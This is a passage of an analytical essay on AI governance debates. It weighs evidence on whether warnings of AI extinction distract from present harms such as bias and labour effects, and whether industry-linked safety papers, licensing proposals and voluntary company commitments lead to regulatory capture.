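| Before the letter | 40 | 60 |
| After the letter, with a fixed total | 70 | 30 |
| After the letter, with growing interest in AI | 70 | 80 |
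| Same month, if nobody had written the letter | 45 | 95 |

If the total number of stories is fixed, the letter clearly takes coverage away from present harms. If interest in AI is growing, the letter can still reduce coverage of present harms, even though that coverage gains 20 stories and the critics seem to be wrong. For example, if a popular new chatbot would have raised the number to 95 without any letter, then the letter reduced coverage of present harms by 15 stories. Nobody can observe the last row of the table, so growth in coverage of both subjects cannot show whether the letter drew attention away from present harms.

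Academic versions of the argument have not solved this problem. In *AI and the falling sky*, Jecker, Atuire and colleagues (2024) argued that existential risk grabs headlines, so people easily amplify it and give it too much weight, which diverts attention from immediate threats. They noted that the philosopher William MacAskill, a leading advocate of longtermism (the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority), accepts that it would direct resources away from present concerns such as global poverty. But Jecker and colleagues did not measure whether resources had shifted, or whether work on the present harms of AI had suffered as a result. They wanted a "wide-angle lens" that would take existential risk seriously alongside other concerns, which is a milder conclusion than Whittaker's.

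Swoboda and colleagues broke the argument into premises. Talk of existential risk is supposed to have four effects: it increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates, lets companies steer discussion toward the future, and leads politicians to legislate for AI that does not exist yet. These effects are then supposed to distract from present harms. For each effect, Swoboda and colleagues asked whether it exists, whether talk of existential risk caused it, and whether it would reduce attention to present harms.

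Swoboda and colleagues judged the distraction argument "largely unsupported", though they accepted that some trade-offs between present and extreme risks were possible. Investment in generative AI did grow nearly eightfold to $25.2 billion, but they thought the simpler explanation was that ChatGPT both attracted the money and caused the fear. Executives have a lot of influence on AI policy, but so did tobacco and energy executives in their industries, and they usually played risks down.

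They are right that the critics had not proved their case, but some of their own evidence for the other side is thin. To show that companies still care about immediate harms, they mention that Google's chief executive called biased images from its Gemini model "unacceptable" and took the feature offline. A company's apology for an embarrassing product doesn't show what its lobbyists discuss with legislators. One of the seven co-authors, Risto Uuk, also worked at the Future of Life Institute, which had published the pause letter.

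### Public concern

The best study of how talk of catastrophe affects readers is by Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich. In 2024 they ran three online survey experiments with a total of 10,800 participants: 3,000 Americans in the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in the second, and 4,800 Americans in the third. Nobody took part in more than one.

Hoes and Gilardi had one group of participants read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another group read about immediate risks, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. The headlines came from real news stories, which ChatGPT had rewritten in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in tone would not affect the results. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within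 ten years, and how significant they would be.

The table shows how the existential headlines changed the average ratings. An asterisk marks results that remained statistically significant after a correction for the number of tests. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with so many tests a few will look significant by chance.

| What participants rated | Earlier study | Third study |
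|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28* (first study) | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18* (first study) | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | +0.36 (second study) | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1–10) | −0.42 (second study) | +0.11 |

The headlines made people somewhat more worried about existential harm. If they had also distracted people from immediate harms, the ratings for those harms should have fallen, but only one of the six did. In the second study, participants who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The p-value after the correction was 0.051, just above the usual cutoff of 0.05, and the larger third study did not reproduce the fall.

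Defenders of the joint papers usually give that one negative result too little attention. A rough calculation from the published figures suggests that the third study is compatible with anything from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4. This is evidence against a fall as large as the one in the second study, but it doesn't rule out a small one. The third study also had no British participants, so it could not check whether Britons had reacted differently.

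In the third study, participants rated AI as more capable of causing immediate harm than existential harm, and immediate harm as more likely, whichever headlines they had read. They thought the two would be about equally serious if they happened. These answers may be out of date. By autumn 2026, according to The Nation's *The Real AI Threat Is Already Here*, the data scientist David Shor was reporting that 64 percent of American voters thought it at least somewhat likely that AI could threaten humanity's survival. The questions differ too much for a direct comparison, but the public is probably more familiar with the idea of extinction now than the participants were.

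The design also limits what the experiments can show about distraction. Participants read five headlines once, which is very different from reading months of coverage. They rated each harm separately, so they could worry more about all of them, whereas an editor with one front page or a senator with one hearing has to choose. Hoes and Gilardi asked some participants to rank the harms, which forces a choice, but the effects they discuss in the article are for the ratings.

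In the University of Zurich's announcement of the study, Hoes said that discussion of long-term risks "is not automatically occurring at the expense of alertness to present problems". Her wording fits the evidence well. A LessWrong post, *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, went much further and treated the study as proof that the distraction claim "simply is not true". A later review, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), says more carefully that the finding weighs against a simple version of the argument about individuals, but leaves open what happens to institutional agendas, funding and regulators' attention. The review also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible, which a survey of readers cannot test.

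There is weaker evidence that alarm about catastrophe makes people more concerned about present harms. In the first Zurich experiment, existential headlines raised participants' ratings of AI's capability to cause immediate harm. This result survived the correction but faded in the third experiment. Häggström also cites a 2023 survey experiment, Friedrich's *Are AI safety and AI ethics memetic rivals*, which was a four-week project for a course on AI governance. According to Häggström, people who first read about AI safety then gave more support to work on problems in AI ethics. The participants were students, and a short course project is weak evidence about the public.

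Other researchers doubt that warnings of extinction do much to rouse the public. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argued that such warnings had not produced sustained mobilization, partly because people avoid thinking about death and cannot connect the danger to their own lives. They tested messages on 1,063 people and found that concern rises more when messages are about jobs, relationships or mental health. If they are right, alarm about extinction would take little attention from present harms, but it would not bring them much attention either. They wrote ten months before the wave of alarm in September 2026, which reached far more people than earlier warnings had.

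### Press coverage and searches

Much of the evidence on the other resources comes from an analysis Grunewald wrote in late 2023. Häggström relies on it, as do Swoboda and colleagues. Grunewald worked in AI governance and acknowledged being closer to the safety side of the debate than the ethics side. The analysis covers five strands of evidence: new policies, Google searches, the Twitter followers of AI ethics advocates, grants to organizations that work on present harms, and the history of environmentalism. Grunewald considered each strand weak by itself but thought that together they gave some reason to believe that attention to existential risk had not so far reduced attention to present harms or resources for addressing them.

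None of the five measures is a count of newspaper articles. The closest are searches and followers, which reflect what the public looked for rather than what editors chose to print. Searches for most topics in AI ethics rose after the two open letters appeared in the spring of 2023. Grunewald built a statistical model to separate the letters' effect from general excitement about AI. It estimated how much searches for each topic changed when interest in existential risk rose, after allowing for interest in AI as a whole.

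| Search topic | Estimated effect of interest in existential risk | Actual change in searches after spring 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic bias | +0.2 (−0.03 to 0.39) | +0.5 |
| AI ethics | −0.1 (−0.24 to −0.02) | +1.0 |
| Copyright | −0.3 (−0.44 to −0.10) | +1.3 |
| Algorithmic Justice League | +0.3 (0.06 to 0.49) | +0.3 |
| Emily Bender | +0.4 (0.20 to 0.59) | −0.1 |

The unit is the standard deviation, a measure of how much searches for a topic usually vary, and the brackets give the range of plausible values. Most of the effects Grunewald estimated were too small to distinguish from zero. The clearest negative effect was on copyright. Searches for it rose, but by the model's estimate they would have risen more without the talk of extinction, as in the last row of the newspaper example. Grunewald mentioned copyright as a possible case of distraction but did not mention "AI ethics",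 whose range is also entirely below zero. The effect on "AI ethics" is tiny, and most people who search for "copyright" are not thinking about AI, so neither result gives the critics much support.

The model also assumes that only general interest in AI affects both searches for existential risk and searches for the other topic. As Grunewald admitted, this is probably false. For example, a television interview in which Bender debated extinction would raise both at once, and the model would wrongly attribute the rise in searches for the other topic to existential risk.

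Whittaker, Bender and Narayanan also gained followers in sudden jumps around the time existential risk was in the news. The critics seem to have won an audience by responding to the alarm. This is evidence against the idea that the alarm silenced them, but it doesn't show that the harms they study got more attention. If journalists call Bender only to ask whether AI will kill everyone, she may become better known without the Dutch benefits scandal getting any more coverage.

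Later accounts describe sharp swings in coverage. In March 2026, the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy observed in *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) that public talk of extinction had faded since 2023, as people began to use AI for work, school and planning birthday parties. Six months later, such talk had returned. Axios reported in *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) that Jacob Coxon's post announcing his resignation from Anthropic drew more than 110 million views.

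These swings would make a good test of the distraction argument. If catastrophe crowds out present harms, stories about biased software, data workers and surveillance should have become more common during the quiet period and rarer in September 2026 than overall interest in AI would predict. But both accounts are journalists' impressions of coverage of catastrophe, and neither includes a count of stories about present harms, so the argument remains largely untested for press coverage.

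### Research money

Funding is a more promising place to look for distraction, because a foundation cannot give the same dollars to two groups. Grunewald compared grants that the Ford Foundation and the MacArthur Foundation, two major funders of AI ethics, made before and after the spring of 2023. Each yearly figure below is the grant's total divided by its length in years.

| Donor and recipient | Grant in 2021 | Grant in 2023 | Change per year |
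|---|---|---|---|
| Ford to the Algorithmic Justice League | $570,000 over 5 years | $1.33 million over 3 years | $114,000 to $443,000 |
| Ford to DAIR | $1 million over 3 years | $1.1 million over 2 years | $333,000 to $550,000 |
| MacArthur to AI for the People | $200,000 over 2 years | $350,000 over 2 years | $100,000 to $175,000 |

In November 2023, ten American philanthropies also promised more than $200 million for work on present harms, but did not say over how many years. So the leading critics' organizations were not losing their funding in the months after the letters. Grunewald's list does not include a renewal of MacArthur's 2021 grant to DAIR, which was $1 million over two years, but the list may be incomplete.

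This evidence is limited. Grunewald noted that grants can take months to arrange, so decisions in the summer of 2023 may have reflected priorities from before the letters. The date of the MacArthur grants within 2023 is also unclear. More importantly, Ford and MacArthur were already committed to this kind of work. Distraction would be more likely among donors who were new to AI in 2023 and had to decide what to fund, or in government research programs and university hiring. The alarm may even have prompted the ten philanthropies' promise, if they wanted to balance the debate. In that case, talk about extinction would have brought money to work on present harms, though the timing alone cannot prove it.

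Newer figures would help, but the debate has continued without them. In January 2025, Swoboda and colleagues still relied on Grunewald's analysis to support their claim that ethics organizations were receiving steady funding. A useful study would track all funding for research on the effects of AI from 2020 on, including grants from companies and governments, and identify where new donors had given. Even if spending on ethics had grown every year, the study would still have to estimate how fast it would have grown without the rise of AI safety.

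### Legislative time

Legislators' time is the resource closest to being fixed. A committee can hold only so many hearings, and a bill that takes a month of debate delays others. The critics' assumption of a fixed supply is reasonable here, so the dispute is mostly about whether talk of catastrophe changed how legislators used their time.

*How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* cites a warning from Britain's House of Lords that exaggerated fears about human existence must not distract policymakers from more immediate issues. The warning is evidence that legislators feared this distraction, but not that it had already happened. The immediate issues the Lords committee had in mind were cyberattacks, child sexual exploitation material, terrorist content and disinformation, which only partly overlap with the critics' list. The committee also said that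 catastrophic risks were less likely but that nobody could rule them out.

Grunewald's main policy evidence was President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and job losses as well as more extreme dangers. Swoboda and colleagues added that California's governor, Gavin Newsom, had signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models. These examples show that governments could deal with present harms while talk of extinction was common, but not how much more they would have done without it or how officials divided their time. An executive order is also weak evidence about a legislature, because a president can add a section to an order without taking floor time from any bill.

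The Bletchley summit is a better example for the critics. Three of its four roundtables on risk concerned subjects related to existential risk, and the other covered democracy, human rights, civil rights and fairness together. Grunewald accepted this as some evidence that existential risk was crowding out other concerns, but argued that an international meeting has good reasons to concentrate on dangers that cross borders, just as environmental summits discuss the climate instead of litter. The British organizers had similarly said that existing international and national processes were better suited to bias and misinformation. This would be a good answer if ministers then put the same effort into those processes, but the roundtables alone don't show whether they did.

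Lastly, Grunewald extends the comparison with environmentalism. Defenders of AI safety sometimes point out that people who work on habitat loss or overfishing rarely complain that climate change distracts from their cause. Grunewald is not convinced that this proves anything, because nearly everyone who cares about the present effects of climate change also cares about its future ones, whereas many people accept only one kind of danger from AI. Air pollution fits the comparison better, since the same emissions often cause both problems. The share of deaths due to air pollution has fallen over the past three decades in high- and middle-income countries, while concern about the climate grew. But it might have fallen faster without climate change on the agenda, the same problem as in the last row of the newspaper example.

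### The reply from the safety side

Häggström, a mathematician who says his heart is mostly on the safety side, called the evidence inconclusive and the critics' certainty premature. He knew of two preliminary studies, by Grunewald and Friedrich, and did not claim that they had refuted the critics. His assessment was fair on the evidence available in 2024. The Zurich experiments have since strengthened his position on public concern, though not on money or legislation.

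Häggström had expected each camp to tell the other to be quiet, but he found that such calls came overwhelmingly from AI ethics. Safety researchers rarely complained to him about the work of ethicists, only about being told to stop talking. This may have less to do with tolerance than with which side felt it was losing. Safety researchers had little reason to complain about distraction when their subject had just begun to get prominent news coverage, and Häggström quotes Geoffrey Hinton ranking the threat from superior machines above bias and discrimination.

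Häggström and Grunewald both thought that the real disagreement is about the size of existential risk. Any attention to the risk is wasted if it is imaginary, but some loss of attention to other problems may be justified if it is real and large. Grunewald concluded that the argument about distraction was drawing attention away from the question of how large the risk is.

They are right that the size of the risk determines whether a shift of attention would be a mistake, but it does not determine whether attention shifts. Someone who believes that AI could kill millions of people can still want to know whether the campaign against that danger is making it harder for welfare applicants to be heard, because other ways of campaigning may affect them less.

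### The argument returns in late 2026

Coxon's resignation on September 8, 2026, and technology executives' subsequent calls for a slowdown revived the distraction argument almost unchanged. In *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, published in The Intercept on September 14, Lennard (2026) argued that whatever the executives believed, talk of existential risk was "a highly convenient way" to avoid dealing with known harms. She found the timing suspicious because the warnings came just as people across the political spectrum were turning against data centers and AI in classrooms.

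Lennard's evidence is about motive and timing, but a convenient warning may be sincere, and it may also fail to distract anyone. Her own examples, mass opposition to data centers and bans on AI in schools, suggest that present harms were still getting considerable attention after three years of intermittent talk about extinction. A decline in those campaigns after the executives spoke would support her argument, but she was writing within a week of Coxon's post, too early to tell. Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* raises the possibility that cause and effect ran the other way. Coxon had said nothing new, and his post may have had such an impact because people were already uneasy about what AI was doing to their lives.

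Others on the political left disagreed with Lennard about how to respond to the alarm. Futrelle's *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* (2026), published in The Nation the same day, told readers to be afraid and called for aggressive regulation. The Contrarian's *The Other AIs* took both positions. It welcomed the alarm for getting more lawmakers to talk seriously about regulation, and pointed to new action by states and cities and a stalled bipartisan bill on AI safety. But it also complained that talk about what AI might decide to do leaves less room for talk about what its makers are choosing to do now. Both effects are possible, since a legislature may spend more time on AI and give most of the extra time to catastrophe.

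Ethan Mollick, a Wharton business school professor outside the fairness and accountability camp, made the argument on November 2, having just published a guide to living with AI. He told Axios that people should obviously worry about an apocalypse, but that he had about a thousand other worries that were already going to come true (Mills, 2026, *AI doomsday hype is "stealing all the attention" from immediate threats*). His main worry was the effect on jobs, and he wanted policies that encourage employers to use AI to assist workers, not replace them. He feared that once panic centered on extinction, nobody would be able to talk about anything else.

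Mollick is a useful witness because he accepts that the catastrophic risk is worth worrying about and spends a lot of time with managers who decide how to use AI. But he gave Mills only an impression. His most specific complaint was about the press, which he said rarely reports the views of workers and managers because "it's all tech people talk". Researchers could check this by counting whom reporters quote, but a shortage of workers in the news might have nothing to do with attention to extinction, since reporters also talked mostly to technology people when the story was about new products.

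Neither Lennard nor Mollick therefore adds evidence that a shift has taken place. Their articles do show how writers can use alarm about extinction to get readers to think about other subjects, in this case data centers, schools and jobs. The Nation's later article used Coxon's resignation in the same way, to introduce reporting on Lavender, a system that the Israeli army used to choose people to target in Gaza. Nobody has measured whether such articles would have found more readers in a quieter month.

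## Did the papers favor voluntary measures and the companies that helped write them?

Lennard called talk of extinction convenient for technology executives because it lets them avoid dealing with known harms. Critics also suspect that the joint papers benefit companies more directly, either by letting them police themselves or by leading to laws that suit the companies whose employees helped write the papers. A paper could do one without the other. A strict licensing plan, for example, leaves little to a company's goodwill but might still protect the largest companies from competition.

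### What the papers left to the companies

Voluntary measures are commitments a company can break without legal penalty. A measure that a company carries out itself can still be legally required, though critics sometimes count all such measures as voluntary. A law could require a developer to test its own model, just as taxpayers fill in their own returns and can go to prison for lying on them. The table therefore separates measures that depend on a company's choice from those a developer would carry out itself even if the law required them.

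| Paper | Depends on the company's choice | Developer would do it even under a legal duty | Needs a law or public authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brundage and colleagues, 2020 | Audits, bounties, sharing of incidents | Internal red teaming, audit trails | Public money for academic computing, but no new law |
| Shevlane and colleagues, 2023 | Delaying or withholding a dangerous model | Much of the testing | Possibly a minimum testing period and approval of risky training runs |
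| Anderljung and colleagues, 2023 | Certification, trials of new safety practices | Risk assessments, monitoring after release | Reporting duties, fines, exclusion from the market, possibly licenses |
| Bengio and colleagues, 2024 | "If-then" commitments until laws exist | Safety cases | Auditors' access, liability, power to license or halt development |
| Chan and colleagues, 2026 | Very little | Reports on automated research | Reporting duties, embedded auditors, means of slowing development |

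The charge of relying on voluntary measures best fits the 2020 paper by Brundage and colleagues. They wanted to make promises easier to check, but companies would still have chosen which promises to make. If a company never claimed its hiring software was fair, outsiders would have had nothing to verify. A few months earlier, two of the paper's co-authors, Clark and Hadfield (2020), had observed in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* that safe use of AI still depended widely on companies' voluntary efforts, and that most regulatory work was self-regulation and industry standard-setting. They proposed that governments set safety goals and let private regulators compete to oversee the companies.

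The charge also fits much of the paper on model evaluation. Shevlane and colleagues wanted outside researchers and auditors to take part. But until a regulator stepped in, the developer would decide whether a test result was bad enough to delay a model, and the developer would lose money from any delay.

The charge fits *Frontier AI Regulation* poorly. Anderljung and colleagues called industry self-regulation "an important first step" but added that government would have to set standards and make companies comply. They thought self-regulation would probably be insufficient even for the best foundation models of 2023. The supervisory authority they proposed could publish the names of companies that broke the rules, as financial regulators do. They also noted that American law lets the Securities and Exchange Commission bar people from running public companies.

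However, voluntary practices play a larger part in Anderljung and colleagues' plan than the passages on enforcement suggest. Developers would work with academics and civil society to try out safety practices, and the successful ones would become industry standards, then national and international standards, and eventually law. They cited the European Union's approach to product safety since the 1980s, in which technical standards supply the details of legal requirements. This is a normal way to regulate a new technology, but it gives whoever writes the early practices a lot of influence over the later law, and the companies can start trials immediately because they have the models.

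Deepak P (2024), in *AI Safety*, had a different worry, that safety measures could give exploitative AI a "veneer of safety". A chatbot that passes a test for help with biological weapons may seem responsible in general, although the test does not cover who labeled its training data or what they were paid. This danger is greatest when a company both runs the test and announces the result, but a government certificate could create the same impression.

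### How an industry captures its regulators

*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) counts a policy as regulatory capture only if it goes against the public interest and does so because of the industry's influence. This is stricter than common usage, which often applies the term to any contact between companies and officials. Under the stricter definition, a law that serves the public interest is not capture, even if companies helped write it. OpenAI employees' names on a paper's title page are therefore evidence of influence at most.

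In *The Steep Cost of Capture*, Meredith Whittaker (2021) described how such influence reaches universities. She argued that the celebrated advances in AI over the previous decade came mainly from data and computing power that a few companies controlled, not from scientific breakthroughs, so academics who wanted to study the newest systems depended on those companies. She compared the situation to the Cold War, when the American military shaped research and punished scientists who dissented.

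Whittaker's argument supports one proposal in the 2020 paper and counts against another. Brundage and colleagues asked governments to buy computing power for academics, which would reduce the dependence she described. But they also proposed paying outsiders to report bias, an idea Whittaker attacked. In a passage that Casilli, a professor at Télécom Paris, posted to a mailing list, she wrote that "AI bias bounties" present discrimination as a matter of faulty code. She argued that this lets engineers judge what counts as bias and denies a say to scholars without training in computer science. She also accused companies of funding their "weakest critics", often groups concerned with AI ethics, who discuss governance in the abstract and take the industry's power for granted.

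Whittaker therefore sees bounties as part of the problem, even though they are the recommendation that does most to answer the complaint about missing harms. She is right that a bounty does nothing about a company's power. But bounties can still help find real faults in products that people are using, so her objection is a good reason to keep them and add other measures.

*Timnit Gebru's Exit From Google Exposes a Crisis in AI*, an article about Gebru's departure from Google in 2020, criticized the practice of company researchers and academics publishing together and attending the same conferences, arguing that it weakens universities as a check on industry. *Confronting Power and Corporate Capture at the FAccT Conference* (Young, Katell and Krafft, 2022) made the same complaint about the leading conference on fairness and accountability. Safety and fairness research have both received company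 money, so that money can't by itself explain why researchers in the two fields disagree.

### What the experts told Wei and colleagues

Much of the industry's influence happens in private, so Wei and colleagues asked people who might have seen it. In January and February 2024, they held 17 interviews of 40 to 60 minutes with congressional staff, academics, and people at think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation. Most were in the United States, and a few were in Europe. None worked at the time for a company that develops general-purpose AI. The interviewer asked what regulation should achieve and what the companies wanted, then showed each expert a table of channels of influence and asked which mattered most in AI policy.

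| Channel | Interviews (of 17) | What it involves |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Deciding which problems and remedies lawmakers discuss |
| Advocacy | 13 | Private meetings, dinners and briefings |
| Academic capture | 10 | Funding laboratories that also need the companies' computing power |
| Information management | 9 | Withholding facts about models, such as what data went into them |
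| Status | 7 | Lawmakers' respect for technical expertise and famous executives |
| Media capture | 7 | Influence over press coverage |

The experts' remarks on agenda-setting are most relevant to the joint papers. One said that announcements such as Anthropic's safety policy and the White House commitments of 2023 in effect "set the agenda for regulation". Another said that companies like to argue over technical details because they know far more about them than legislators do. A British expert added that turning a political question into a technical discipline can shut out groups with a stake in the answer. Shevlane and colleagues had a sound technical reason for leaving out harms that a model test cannot detect. But if legislators then treat model tests as the main tool of AI policy, the subjects left out of one paper may be left out of the law as well, without anyone intending it.

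Companies can also gain influence through their expertise. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) points out that policymakers who know they lack knowledge turn to those who have it, who in this field are often the dominant companies. Anderljung and colleagues warned that under their own plan, rules informed by private-sector expertise could favor the industry "to the detriment of society". Their remedies included hiring experts into government, rotating officials between roles, and making former regulators wait before working for companies they had regulated. These are sensible, but government expertise can also come from industry. One expert in the interview study said that outside money pays for some government positions, and that companies can fill the gap.

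Wei and colleagues cite figures showing that industry hired 85 percent of the Washington lobbyists who worked on AI in 2023, and that 77 percent of senior European Commission officials' registered meetings on AI that year were with industry. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of quotations in the *New York Times*, in which 67 percent came from technology companies and 6 percent from civil society. These figures support the critics' complaint about whom officials and reporters listen to, but they cannot show what officials would have decided after hearing from more people.

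Most of the experts did not think that American AI policy was already captured. Most worried more about companies obtaining weak rules or none than about the classic form of capture, in which established companies ask for heavy regulation to keep new competitors out. Only three discussed using regulation against competitors, and one of them thought companies were not yet trying to do this because they had not made AI a commercial success. That reason is no longer convincing now that investors are waiting for OpenAI and Anthropic to sell shares to the public.

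The counts are only a rough guide because they come from 17 interviews, and the experts chose from a list the researchers gave them. The experts also named 14 different goals for AI regulation. People who disagree about what the public interest requires can also disagree about whether a rule is a case of capture.

Birhane and colleagues later defined 27 mechanisms of capture and found 249 instances of them in 100 news articles. The arguments that most often accompanied these instances were that regulation stifles innovation, that rules are red tape, and that the national interest is at stake. All three are normally used to argue for less regulation. The study does not measure how much capture occurs, and newspapers report some kinds of influence more than others. Still, its results fit the interviews better than they fit the idea that companies mainly use fear of catastrophe to get strict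 rules.

### The case against licensing

The licensing proposal in *Frontier AI Regulation* intensified the worry about strict rules. Licenses can favor large companies because much of the cost of complying is fixed. Suppose every licensed developer must spend $20 million a year on tests, auditors and lawyers. A company with annual revenue of $20 billion would spend 0.1 percent of it, while a start-up with revenue of $40 million would spend half. The large company might welcome the rule despite the cost.

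Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan opposed licensing in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, published in June 2023, before *Frontier AI Regulation* came out in July. They were responding to the general idea of licensing, which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had recommended to the Senate in May. They argued that the cost of training a capable model keeps falling, so a government could restrict such models to a few developers only with drastic surveillance. They also thought that concentration would make AI less safe, because a single flaw could affect thousands of products that rely on the same few models.

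Jeremy Howard, whom Anderljung and colleagues thanked for his feedback, replied to the paper that July in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*. He argued that nobody can guarantee the safety of a general-purpose model, just as nobody can for a general-purpose computer, because the harm depends on what people do with it. He wanted governments to regulate uses instead. He mainly feared that licensed companies would have the full models while everyone else had only restricted products, an advantage that would grow as AI became more powerful. Howard thought openness would leave society better able to defend itself.

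Anderljung and colleagues anticipated part of this criticism, warning that licenses could concentrate power in the companies that held them and that governments could abuse the power to restrict AI. They proposed subsidies to help smaller developers comply, powers to stop abuses of market dominance, and government support for wide access to low-risk systems. It is hard to accuse them of hiding the problem, but they covered it in much less detail than the safety standards, and they did not say which authority would break up an excessive concentration of power or when it should act.

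Much of the disagreement depends on whether the most capable models will remain expensive to train, which Anderljung and colleagues listed among their uncertainties. One expert whom Wei and colleagues interviewed said that regulatory barriers to entry hardly matter when a single training run costs a billion dollars. In the invented example, the $20 million would add only 2 percent to that cost, and the start-up could not have afforded the training anyway. If training stays this expensive, licensing would be workable and would exclude few competitors. If training becomes cheap, Kapoor and Narayanan's objection is much stronger, because many more people could build dangerous models and enforcement would have to reach all of them. Anderljung and colleagues accepted that it might then be better to regulate uses and to defend against dangerous ones.

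Howard's worry about unequal access remains even on the expensive path, because high costs concentrate power even without a license. A license might worsen that concentration by giving it official approval, or it might give the public some control over companies that would have dominated the field anyway. The outcome depends largely on the license's conditions, most of which the paper left open.

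Groups other than AI companies could also capture a regulator. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues against a central government regulator partly because AI threatens the income of doctors, lawyers, teachers, banks and media companies, who could press the regulator to protect them. Any agency with broad powers faces this risk, but the argument is weaker against a regulator limited to the dangers that Anderljung and colleagues had in mind, because a lawyer who wants to keep chatbots out of legal work gains little from tests of whether a model can help with biological weapons.

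### What became of the voluntary promises

While people argued about licenses, companies made voluntary commitments. In July 2023 seven of them, including OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Anthropic, agreed to eight such commitments at the White House. In May 2024, 16 companies from several countries signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul.

| Promise | On bias | On labor | On extreme risk |
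|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, July 2023 | Report effects on fairness; prioritize research on discrimination | Support training for students and workers | Test new models for biological, cyber and other dangers |
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | Prioritize research on "societal risks", without naming bias | Nothing specific | Set risk thresholds; do not develop or deploy a model that cannot be kept below them |
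| White House accord, September 2026 | Nothing specific among its main terms | Nothing specific among its main terms | Internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee |

The 2023 commitments covered more of the critics' concerns than their reputation suggests. On bias, however, the companies promised research and reporting, with no obligation to fix a biased product or compensate anyone it had harmed. On labor, they promised to support training, which helps people learn to use AI but does nothing for the people who label its data. The Seoul text was stricter on extreme risk and vaguer on everything else. It resembled the "if-then" commitments that Bengio and colleagues wanted, but each company set its own thresholds.

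In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang and colleagues scored the 16 companies that had by then signed the first set of promises, using what each had made public. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and the average was a little over half. The companies did worst on protecting their models' weights from theft, where the average was 17 percent and 11 of them scored zero. A zero may mean that a company kept its security measures secret, not that it had none. But outsiders cannot check a promise if the measures are secret, a problem Brundage and colleagues had complained about in 2020, three years before the White House accepted these promises.

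Anthropic's safety policy was a harder test, because the company had made a pledge that could have become very expensive to keep. It had promised to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate for the models it was building. It dropped the pledge in February 2026, and Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Whether this also broke its Seoul promise is debatable, since the company decides which risks are intolerable.

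Anthropic's reasoning is understandable, because a careful company that stops alone may let a careless one take the lead. But the decision makes the pledge useless in a close race, when a company is under the most pressure to cut corners. Anderljung and colleagues expected self-regulation to be insufficient, and Anthropic's decision is good evidence that they were right. It also supports the fairness and accountability researchers who distrusted the promises from the start. The two groups agree more on this point than their arguments about extinction suggest.

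The next agreement, a White House accord on superintelligence, was also voluntary. President Trump and the heads of six companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, signed it on September 29, 2026. According to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), Trump said he would name someone to oversee it. He called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. An outside auditor could improve on the 2023 promises if it is independent and publishes its findings, but a week after the signing the accord had no track record to assess.

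### Do warnings of catastrophe serve the companies?

If the companies gain from fear of their products, their employees' part in writing about extreme risk looks worse. In September 2026, the British socialist writer Richard Seymour called AI risk "100 percent bullshit" and said that technology executives had spent more than a decade making claims about it "as a PR game". Phillips (2026), in *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk*, connects this view to "criti-hype", a term the technology scholar Lee Vinsel coined in 2021 for criticism that exaggerates a technology's power and so helps the people selling it. In an article that The Nation quoted, Seymour added that treating machines as if they had purposes of their own hides the purposes of the people who build them.

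David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises Trump on AI, made a similar accusation from the political right. He wrote on X that "Anthropic is running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". The Nation explains the charge to mean that frightened politicians would pass rules protecting existing companies from competition.

Seymour and Sacks agree about the companies' sincerity but not about what the companies want. Seymour thinks the warnings advertise a product, while Sacks thinks they are meant to produce regulation. A company could want both, but evidence for one is not evidence for the other. Their remedies also conflict, because someone who thinks the warnings are a trick to get regulation will want less of it, while most left-wing critics of AI companies want more. Sacks also has his own interests as an investor. Two years earlier, Wei and colleagues had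 questioned the sincerity of some complaints about capture, particularly those from businesses that would benefit from fewer rules.

Phillips, writing in the socialist magazine Jacobin, was arguing with his own side. He accepts that AI companies exaggerate, and that earlier panics about nanotechnology and the Large Hadron Collider came to nothing. But he argues that people still need to examine the evidence even when companies have a plausible motive for lying, and that many of those giving warnings are academics, officials or whistleblowers with no stake in the industry. One of his examples is Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England, who has warned about the danger AI poses to banks' systems.

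His point about independence is a good answer to the claim that the whole subject is a public relations exercise. It also applies to the joint papers, since Bengio and colleagues came mainly from universities. But Bailey's warning was about banks, not extinction, so it supports taking AI seriously without supporting the most alarming forecasts. Phillips himself says readers can doubt extinction and still think AI is more dangerous than Seymour allows.

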